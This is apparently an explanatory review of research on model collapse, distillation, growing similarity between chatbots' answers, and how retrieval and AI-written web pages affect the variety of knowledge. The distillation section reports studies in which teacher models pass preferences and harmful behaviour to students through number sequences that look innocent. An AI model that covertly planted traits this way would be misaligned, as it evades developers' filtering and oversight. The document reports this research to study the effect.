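In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text, later models got worse at predicting real articles. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

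The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

The experiment probably exaggerates how fast variety disappears, because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search. Beam search is a form of amplification because it looks for the most probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random. Variety disappears much more slowly when copying is nearly faithful. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a simple model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. If a word that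 appeared ten times lasted 20 generations, one that appeared 1,000 times would last about 2,000.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new collection for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests whether models stay faithful to their starting data, not whether human writing survives.)

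Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Suppose the first model has a squared error of 1 because its training sample is finite. If each generation trains only on the previous model's output, the squared error grows by 1 each generation. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/i of the training set in generation i, so it adds 1/i² to the squared error.

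| Training data | Error after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Newest batch only, but larger each time | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| All batches so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The middle row shows that a larger training set isn't enough if developers discard the original data. In the bottom row, the original data make up only 1% of the total after 100 generations, but the error hardly grows.

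A model can still lose details when its average error is limited, though. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a generator of face images, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but the generator seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

Even a limited error can be costly. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse a model that gets a share p of its training examples from a synthetic source with a systematic error of size c². For a simple linear model with d parameters, n examples and noise σ²,

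error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c².

Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, so even 1% synthetic data eventually stops the model from improving, unless that data is accurate. But the damage from 1% is very small because the formula squares p. If σ² and c² are both 1, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples per parameter when 1% of the data is synthetic, at 100 when 10% is, and at 4 when 50% is.

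Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures of original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the models' improvement. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they didn't train on enough data to confirm this.

### What counts as collapse?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues conclude that accumulating data prevents collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent it. Both can be right, because a model's error can stay limited and still be higher than with real data alone.

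Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error that grows without limit, a loss of variety or the disappearance of rare material. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In it, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

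Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers deleting all their old data, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Their assessment isn't fully independent, because Schaeffer and two of the other three authors have worked on accumulation studies.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the debate over model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) surveys the debate and still concludes that collapse is real and has a sound theoretical basis. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) gives a counterexample, in which generations of simple neural networks trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset.

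### A student and a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's output, often to get a smaller, cheaper model. For example, Wei and colleagues mention Orca, which its developers fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A student can pick up traits from a teacher's text that the text doesn't appear to contain. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

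Harmful behaviour can pass to a student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then had this model generate number sequences, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers.

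The effect depends on training. When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers in the model's input instead of fine-tuning it on them, its preferences didn't change. A chatbot that only retrieves another model's article should therefore be influenced by what the article says, while a model that trains on the article might also pick up the other model's hidden traits.

These traits usually pass only between models that started from the same or closely matched weights. Among the GPT models in one test, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed them to each other, and they reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the teacher's internal activity that the student learns to reproduce. This suggests that hidden traits are more likely to spread from one version of a company's model to the next than between competitors'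 models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a newer finding by Draganov and colleagues that traits can pass between different models if the training prompts cover many topics.

The students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments trained on text from a single teacher. On the web, one model's text is mixed with text by people and many other models, which would probably weaken the effect.

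### When a student's text reaches its teacher

If a teacher trains a student, and that student trains another, each step can add errors, but the chain eventually ends. Errors can keep building up in a loop because it has no last step.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) identifies which models in a network collapse, meaning that their error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. The result covers several standard statistical models, such as linear regression. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a group with no stable source of information. A stable source can be human data or a model that no longer changes.

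Wu and colleagues simulated a frozen teacher passing data to a network of four other models, and no model's error exceeded five times that of the comparison model. They then added one link so that the teacher learned from one of its students. The teacher had no other source, so the two formed a closed loop. After 50 rounds, the largest error in the network was over 80 times that of the comparison model. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

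By the same theorem, feedback from the student wouldn't have made the teacher collapse if the teacher had also trained on human data every round. Commercial developers generally reuse old human data, so a completely closed loop is unlikely among them.

A network can, however, harm a model that has plenty of human data. If 90% of a model's data is human and 10% comes from a closed loop, the model still collapses under Wu and colleagues' definition, though this could take a very long time. The model takes on a tenth of the loop's error, and therefore a hundredth of its squared error, so the loop's squared error has to grow by 100 to add 1 to the model's.

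### The cases side by side

| | One model trained on itself | Student and teacher | Models training on shared text | Models retrieving shared text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a loop? | Yes | Only if the teacher learns from the student | Usually | Yes, if people publish the answers and search engines find them |
| Time for one pass | Usually months | One training run | Usually months | Possibly days |
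| Does removing a document undo its effect? | No, the developer has to retrain | No, the developer has to retrain | No, the developer has to retrain | Yes, unless copies survive |
| Weight of one document | Tiny | Usually tiny | Tiny | Often a tenth of the retrieved text |
| Who selects the text? | The developer | The developer | People who publish it, then developers | People who publish it, then search engines |
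| Can another model supply missing information? | No | Yes, from teacher to student | Yes, in every direction | Yes, in every direction |
| Diversity most at risk | Within the model | Between student and teacher | Between models | Both kinds |

Variety can disappear faster when each document has more weight. By the earlier drift formula, variety halves in about seven rounds when models copy from ten articles, and in about 70,000 rounds when they copy from 100,000. Druck and Smith describe Replace All, in which a model reads only its own articles, as the version of their simulation most like retraining. That version led to RAG collapse on most questions within ten rounds.

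*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when a fixed model repeatedly rewrites its own text, the sentences can become more varied rather than less.

A developer can choose a good teacher and delete unsuitable examples, but filtering text by its meaning may not control which traits the student inherits (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). On the web, the people who publish and rank text usually aren't even trying to produce good training data.

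### Stable models can still grow alike

Wu and colleagues assume that all the models are trying to learn the same thing, so any lasting difference between them is an error. Wei and colleagues let each model have its own real data, so their setup can show how a network can reduce useful differences between models without making any of them unstable.

In the earlier Bitcoin example, the two developers' articles average 0 and 10, and half of the training data is generated. That half can be either the model's own output or text from the shared pool.

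| Source of the generated half | First model settles at | Second model settles at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The shared pool | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Both arrangements are stable, so a developer who checked only for growing errors would miss that the shared pool has halved the difference between the models.

More real data weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With 20% generated data, the gap would still shrink from 10 to 8. Models can therefore become more alike even when model collapse is prevented.

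### When a network slows the decline

A network can also protect a model that would decline alone. If four models each have an independent 37% chance of losing a rare answer, the chance that all four lose it is about 2%. A model trained only on its own output has little chance of recovering a lost answer, but a model in a network can relearn it from another model's text.

In simulations by Wu and colleagues, two models trained only on each other, and their errors grew steadily. A third model learned from one of them and from a model with access to human data. Its error also grew, but more slowly. In linear regression, if the third model took half its data from the closed loop, its squared error would grow about a quarter as fast as the loop's.

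Models can also fill gaps in each other's knowledge. Vu and colleagues compared four simple models with an ideal model trained on all the developers' real data. A small or moderate share of generated data brought the four closer to the ideal than none did, especially when they relied more on their developers' private data. A model trained only on its own output can't gain information this way.

These benefits depend on other models keeping what one model has lost. If all the developers tune their models towards the same familiar answers, the models may lose the same rare ones, and the pool then can't restore them. Liu and Han's eight language models all drifted in the same direction, which shows that a mixed group can decline together.

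## Are today's models alike because they read each other's text?

Reading each other's text is probably not the main reason today's models are alike. Models from different companies give similar answers even without searching the web, and early chatbots already gave much more similar answers than people do. Shared training data and similar fine-tuning are likelier causes. Retrieval currently seems to make each model's answers more varied, though this could change as more of the web becomes machine-written.

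### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from chatbot users to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times. The average embedding similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The maximum is 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2. A single model's answers to the same question were also similar, averaging above 0.8 for 79% of the questions.

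But answers to the same question share a topic, so they will look alike even if they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer in a sample of Jiang and colleagues' data. Pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70, close to the bottom of the range for different models. About 20% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of the pairs in the original study. However, the 61% comes from comparing each model's answers with its own other answers, so it is evidence of repetition within models, not agreement between them.

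Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither team has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do have a human comparison. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. Individually, the models scored about as well as the people, but their answers were much closer together:

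| Test | Average distance between people | Average distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| A chain of associated words | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Some of the gap comes from style. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids embeddings by asking models for one word. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers, while 31% of American students in an older survey named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare. When he counted only each model's most frequent answer, the top answer got 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% of people's, so the agreement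 doesn't come only from each model repeating itself. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

### Shared mistakes

Two models can agree because both answer a question correctly, so some researchers measure how often models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

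Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and might attract people too. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and when two models both give the true answer to a question with a faulty key, their agreement counts as a shared error. These false errors would make up a larger share of the errors recorded for accurate models, which make fewer real ones. This could explain part of another of Kim and colleagues' findings, that more accurate models agree more often when wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models improve, especially in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

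One striking result about forecasting is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two programs pick forecasts at random between 0 and 1, independently of each other, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

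(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two programs with nothing in common would therefore score about as high as the chatbots did.

### Are models becoming more alike?

How much more alike models have become depends on the test. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to under 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

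Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures to follow five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, but it rose by 9.6% when the researchers matched the answers sentence by sentence. The models also shared less of their wording. The sentence-level measure is probably the better guide to content, since it correlated more closely with human judgments of meaning (0.61 against 0.42).

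Qiu and colleagues found a clearer change within models. Of the 22 within-model measures that changed significantly, 17 showed a model's answers to the same question becoming more alike. Models may therefore be repeating themselves more without becoming more like one another.

Parikh's results are also mixed. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tend to give more conventional one-word answers than older ones, but several of the latest Claude models give less conventional ones. He found no significant overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

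### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Models favour the same answers before any fine-tuning |
| Similar fine-tuning | Agreement grows during fine-tuning |
| Distillation from the same strong models | Students share their teachers' unusual answers |
| Shared search indexes | Models agree more when they search |
| Generated web text in training data | Agreement grows as generated text spreads, mainly on topics with a lot of it |

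Shared search indexes can't explain most of the similarity described so far, because nearly all of these models answered without searching the web. Parikh's panel included one model built around search, Perplexity's Sonar. Its answers were less conventional than the average for models from the large American labs, but one model is very little evidence.

The timing also counts against generated web text as the main cause. The earliest models in Patel and colleagues' sample probably learned mostly from text written before ChatGPT came out. Yet they were already only 0.50 apart on the unusual-uses test, compared with 0.74 for the people in Wenger and Kenett's study. The later fall to just under 0.40 is less than half as large as the gap between people and those early models. The two studies used the same embedding model but different instructions and lists of objects, so this comparison is only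 approximate.

The overlap in training data that Vu and colleagues documented fits the early similarity better. Parikh also tested four open base models. He took the panel's most popular answers in each category, usually about six, and checked which one had the highest probability under each base model. It was the panel's top answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But these base models are recent enough that their training data could include generated text, so the result doesn't separate the effect of human-written training data from that of machine-written data.

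The models aren't just repeating the most common words. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but 92% of the answers to "Name a vegetable" were "carrot". If models picked among the panel's answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourite would get 12% of the answers on average, not 63%. Training data could still be the cause, because a word's overall frequency isn't the same as how often people give it as an example of a vegetable.

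Fine-tuning then makes the common answers much more common. For one version of OLMo 3, the share of answers matching the panel's most common answer rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed it little. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to give one-word answers.

Fine-tuning can also introduce a shared answer that the base model didn't favour. Across Parikh's panel, "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". The OLMo base model never produced it in 199 tries, but the model produced it 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then reduced this to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, it was the word that a made-up random-word tool returned most often.

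Preference tuning seems to matter more for longer answers. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during preference tuning, and that the models came to share more wording. The same institute developed both, so their tuning may be more alike than that of models from two competitors.

Later training can also make models less alike. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base model and found that their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

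Distillation is harder to test because companies rarely disclose it. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. One may derive from the other, or both from a common source. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers. No pair stood out after he accounted for how often each model avoids the common answers and how unusual its alternatives are, but the test would easily miss a link between two particular models. When he pooled the pairs by family, related models shared more rare answers than expected.

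If many companies distilled from the same few models, their models would all become more alike, without any one pair being unusually similar. Fine-tuning data could have the same effect, since other models write many of the examples. Models can learn each other's answers from datasets that developers assemble deliberately, even if none of that text appears on the web.

Models from the same company are only slightly more alike than models from different companies. Wenger and Kenett found that five Llama models were on average 0.441 apart on the unusual-uses test, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the wording of models' explanations on a statistics exam and found an average similarity of 0.509 within companies and 0.481 between them. So models are probably alike mainly because of things that companies share, such as public web text and similar tuning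 methods.

Generated web text may still have contributed to the recent increase in similarity that Patel and colleagues found. But distillation and common training techniques could also have increased it over the same period, and the study can't separate these causes.

### Does retrieval make answers more varied?

The most direct test so far, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that it does. The study gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. The models answered once from memory and once with passages from the top 20 Google results. Software then split the answers into separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

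They measured variety as the effective number of distinct claims. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally common claims give an effective number of 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three make up 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6.

| Source | Average effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
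| Models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| The top 40 search results themselves | About 3,100 |

Retrieval thus increased variety by about 70%, but the models' answers were still much less varied than the web pages. Variety also rose over time in most model families. This doesn't contradict Patel and colleagues, who measured the distance between models.

The benefit may be smaller for ordinary chatbots. The researchers shuffled the order of the more relevant passages, so a model could receive different ones from one prompt to the next. A chatbot that gets the same top pages every time has less material to draw on. The test also measured variety across 200 different prompts, not across repeated answers to a single prompt.

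The study also did not measure how similar the models were to one another. All 27 models drew on the same search results, so retrieval could have made them more alike even as each one's answers became more varied. Someone could check this with the same data by comparing how similar the models' claims are with and without retrieval.

The simulations in which retrieval reduces variety don't conflict with this result, because the models in them end up reading much less varied pages. Retrieval adds variety only when the pages are more varied than the model's own answers. In the earlier basketball example, a model that names Michael Jordan 90% of the time gives more varied answers if 60% of the pages it reads favour him. But if amplification has raised his share of the pages to 96%, and the model reproduces that mix, two of its answers will differ only about 8% of the time, compared with 18% without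 search.

Today's web is closer to the first round of Druck and Smith's simulations than to the later rounds, when the model's own articles have replaced many of the original pages. The conversations that Kong and colleagues studied had no relevant outside text, so they couldn't gain variety from it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* warns that the benefit of retrieval may depend on the sources remaining human-written.

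The searches took place on 1 January 2026, when chatbots were already citing many machine-written pages. Retrieval still increased variety, but without a similar test from before ChatGPT, it isn't clear whether the benefit has already shrunk.

### Studies that could isolate the loop

Researchers could test this by giving several models the same questions and letting them search either today's pages or only pages archived before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The questions, such as which nineteenth-century novels are best, would need to have answers that haven't changed since then. If the loop matters, answers based on today's pages should be more alike, either within each model or between models.

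Today's pages differ from older ones in other ways too, so a third group of tests could use today's pages after removing those that a detector flags as machine-written. If the answers became more varied again, generated text would be the likely cause of the similarity. The detector would miss articles that people had paraphrased from a chatbot.

Researchers could also compare how the distance between models changes over time on topics with a lot of generated text and on topics with little. Comparing changes helps because the two kinds of topic may already differ in other ways. For example, topics with a lot of generated text may more often be about products, since companies publish many machine-written pages about them. Suppose the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.40 on topics where generated text has spread widely, and from 0.50 to 0.45 on similar topics where it hasn't. Changes that affect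 all topics equally, such as new tuning methods, would explain the shared fall of 0.05, and generated text might explain the other 0.05.

To test the effect of shared search results, researchers could have two models answer each question with no pages, with the same ten pages, and with a different ten pages each, drawn from one larger set of results. If the models agreed with each other more when given the same pages than when given different ones, using the same search engine would be making them more alike, regardless of who wrote the pages.

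To test separately for training coupling, researchers could train two small models on different halves of a 2021 web crawl and two more on different halves of a 2026 crawl, using the same amount of text and no fine-tuning. The models in each pair would share no documents, developers or tuning data. If the 2026 pair were more alike, something about the newer web would be responsible. Repeating the test without the pages flagged as machine-written would show how much of the effect came from detectable machine text.

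## What could keep variety in the loop?

Variety is most likely to last if people keep publishing independent writing and search systems keep passing it on to models. In simulated loops, splitting retrieved pages into smaller passages made collapse less common, but keeping the original pages in the index did not prevent it. When models trained on each other's text, using a more varied set of models slowed the decline. The evidence for other remedies, such as filters and watermarks, is more indirect.

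### Will people keep writing?

The amount of fresh human text needed to keep variety in the loop depends on how models use the text they retrieve. A few new human texts can limit drift if models copy answers faithfully, but human text has to make up a large share of what they read if they amplify common answers.

Publishers may produce less human-written text if AI tools take away their readers. For decades, websites let search engines use their pages for free because the engines linked back to them. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) reports that this arrangement is breaking down because AI tools now answer questions from a site's text without sending readers to it, so the site loses traffic and revenue.

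People who take up chatbots eventually search less. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht that compared chatbot adopters with people who hadn't started yet. People counted as adopters once they had visited a chatbot at least weekly for three weeks in a row. They used traditional search engines about as much as before for roughly five months, but their searches then fell by 21.7%. The study didn't count visits to publishers, which could fall more than searches if search engines also answer more questions themselves, or less if people click on the links in chatbots' answers.

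Variety could also shrink if people keep writing but get their content from a model. In Druck and Smith's example, a writer asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films, then writes the whole article by hand. The number of human-written articles could stay the same while the amount of original human content falls. Writers copied each other before chatbots by relying on Google's top results, but Druck and Smith point out that AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

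People may also learn less and so have less to write about. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand markets and their own tolerance for risk. People usually learn both at once, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. A programmer who fixes a rare bug might post the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, but if an AI agent fixes the bug, there may be no post.

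MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarizes research whose model has a tipping point. If the stock of general knowledge falls below a certain level, people no longer learn enough to maintain it, and knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together. Very accurate AI makes this decline more likely because it gives people less reason to learn for themselves. The proposed policy is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The summary cites falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence.

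*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but says the result depends on how sharply people cut back on learning, which the economists didn't measure. It also doubts their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, and considers deliberately imprecise AI mostly unworkable. Both sides support the milder remedy of strengthening the forums, repositories and other institutions that collect what people know.

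### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates what happens when AI makes common knowledge easier to get than rare knowledge. Knowledge collapse here means that the range of information people can get, and of what they think is worth looking for, narrows over time.

The model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each person chooses to do their own research, use AI or do nothing. Research draws a sample from the whole curve, while AI costs less but returns only ideas near the middle. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the latest 100 samples. People earn more when their sample brings the public curve closer to the true one, so they have a reason to look for rare ideas that others have neglected.

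Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. He describes the 20% result as 2.3 times further from the truth. (He gives the ratio for a 50% discount as 3.2, but the distances imply about 4.4.)

These results depend heavily on how much AI leaves out. By default, AI never returns anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes over 40% of the curve. When the limit is two standard deviations, which excludes about 5%, the effect is minimal. People also did better when they learned quickly that rare ideas had become valuable.

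The loss keeps growing only if each generation takes the previous one's knowledge to be everything there is. Otherwise, the rare ideas disappear once and the loss stops. If everyone relies on AI, and each generation's full range is a bell curve as wide as the knowledge it inherited, the spread would shrink to about 42% of its previous size each generation, and to about 7% of the original after three. Peterson notes that a generation could also be one pass through AI systems, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article.

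### The "vicious cycle" reports

*What and Whose Knowledge?*, the comparison of 27 models with Google results described earlier, found that variety had risen in most model families over three years. It did not test a feedback cycle, but in October 2026 the press drew on it to report that chatbots could cause a global knowledge collapse through a "vicious cycle", as in Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026) on TechRadar.

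*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, also gets the main figure slightly wrong. It describes GPT-5, the most varied model, as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. In the study, Google's search results were at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5 (an effective number of 3,110 claims against 2,621), so GPT-5 was about 16% less varied.

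In the same comparison, the search results contained a wider range of claims than any model's answers, so the web still holds independent information. This is some evidence that people still add information that models don't, but many of the pages may be years old, so it doesn't show whether people are adding it as fast as before. Detectors classify at least half of new articles and pages as human-written, but they can't detect whether the writer took the substance from a chatbot. A better measure would be the share of claims in newly published articles that models don't make when they answer from memory.

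Peterson suggests publicly funding rare knowledge, much as governments already support scholarship and the arts, and considering the income of journalists who produce new information instead of passing on existing information. Such policies could increase the supply of new human-written text, but they would not ensure that a chatbot retrieves it.

### Smaller passages and older pages

Smaller chunks of text reduced collapse in some of the 68 experiments Druck and Smith ran while designing their simulations. If the search returns only a paragraph about xQc, the model has to find the other streamers on other pages.

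This test used an actual loop, but Druck and Smith give no figures for it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Smaller passages can also leave out important context. For example, a model may retrieve a paragraph that recommends a restaurant without the later warning that the restaurant has closed.

Longer answers may also help. In the early experiments, GPT-5.1 gave very short answers, which became short articles, and the answers collapsed quickly. Druck and Smith then changed the prompt to get longer answers. A longer answer can name more options, so fewer disappear when it becomes an article.

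Keeping older human-written pages in the index may not be enough to preserve variety, because pages affect an answer only if the search returns them. The Search version kept all the original pages available throughout, some of them already AI-written, yet 74% to 83% of questions still ended in collapse, depending on the model and the type of question.

A search system could instead reserve some places in the results for older human pages. The earlier amplification model gives a rough idea of how many it would need. Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages, 60% of human pages favour Michael Jordan, and the model squares the odds of whatever it reads. If Jordan also starts with 60% of the generated pages, his share of what the model reads settles as follows:

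| Places reserved for human pages | Jordan's share settles at |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 96% |
| 3 of 10 | 86% |
| 5 of 10 | 75% |
| 7 of 10 | 65% |

With amplification this strong, reserving one place would do little, while reserving five would keep James on a quarter of the pages. Nobody has measured how strongly commercial chatbots amplify, so the number of places needed could be quite different.

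Pages archived before ChatGPT's launch would be the easiest to trust as human-written. They would work well for a question about nineteenth-century novels but not for one about the best current Twitch streamers. For recent topics, the reserved places would have to go to new pages written by people, which are harder to identify.

### Does a more varied set of models help?

Diversity among models can help preserve variety when they train on each other's text, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. Hodel and West divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and then wrote continuations of passages from it. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them among the copies again and repeated the process for ten rounds. They ran the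 experiment with OPT-125m and with GPT-2, two old models of about the same size.

Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first, because it had trained on all the original text, while each of 16 models had seen only about 50,000 tokens. But the single model then got worse quickly, and the group of 16 improved. The best number of models therefore depends on how many rounds count:

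| Rounds included in the average | Best number of models |
|---|---|
| First two (GPT-2) or three (OPT-125m) | 1 |
| All ten, both models | 4 |
| All ten, a larger model (OPT-350m) | 16 |

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text that resembles its own output, while another model's text can contain things the first never learned or has forgotten. Each model in a larger group also trains on less generated text per round, which alone could slow the damage. After further tests, Hodel and West concluded that neither the amount of training text nor the number of models fully explained the results.

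Hodel and West found that adding models helped only if the models differed. When they added models that were similar to one another, the group still declined. A pair of one OPT model and one GPT-2 model did better than two models from the same family. Another chatbot trained on the same public web pages and tuned in the same way may therefore add little protection. A model trained on text that the others lack, such as the archives of a local newspaper, would probably add more.

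Another experiment replaced 10% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round. This helped the single model most, but a group of models still did better over many rounds.

Making the models' word choice more random was a poor substitute for using different models. At a temperature of 1, the single model did slightly better overall and the larger groups did slightly worse. At a temperature of 2, the larger groups did much worse. Randomness makes a model's text more varied but can't add facts the model never learned.

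The experiment measured how well models predict human text, not how many different answers they give. The models generated text with beam search, which amplifies common wording, so a single model may decline more slowly in practice. The experiment also tested training, and mixing models may help less when they only retrieve each other's pages. In the conversation experiments described earlier, mixing models increased variety in one study but not reliably in another.

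Hodel and West recommend that companies disclose more about their training data and that someone monitor how similar models are becoming. They also suggest subsidies for specialised models that use less common data or serve minority communities, and limits on how dominant any one model can become. They compare this to banking, where governments protect different kinds of banks partly so that they don't all fail together.

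### Filtering out AI-written pages

A search system could run a detector on every page and drop those it classifies as AI-written. Druck and Smith list this as a possible remedy but did not test it. ChatGPT doesn't appear to do it now, given how many AI-written pages it cites.

Even a good filter would let some pages through. Suppose people publish ten articles made from a chatbot's answers, and the detector has a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the Replace One simulation, a single such article was enough for some questions to collapse. Detectors may also have trouble with AI text that a person has edited, and they would miss an article that someone wrote by hand from a chatbot's list.

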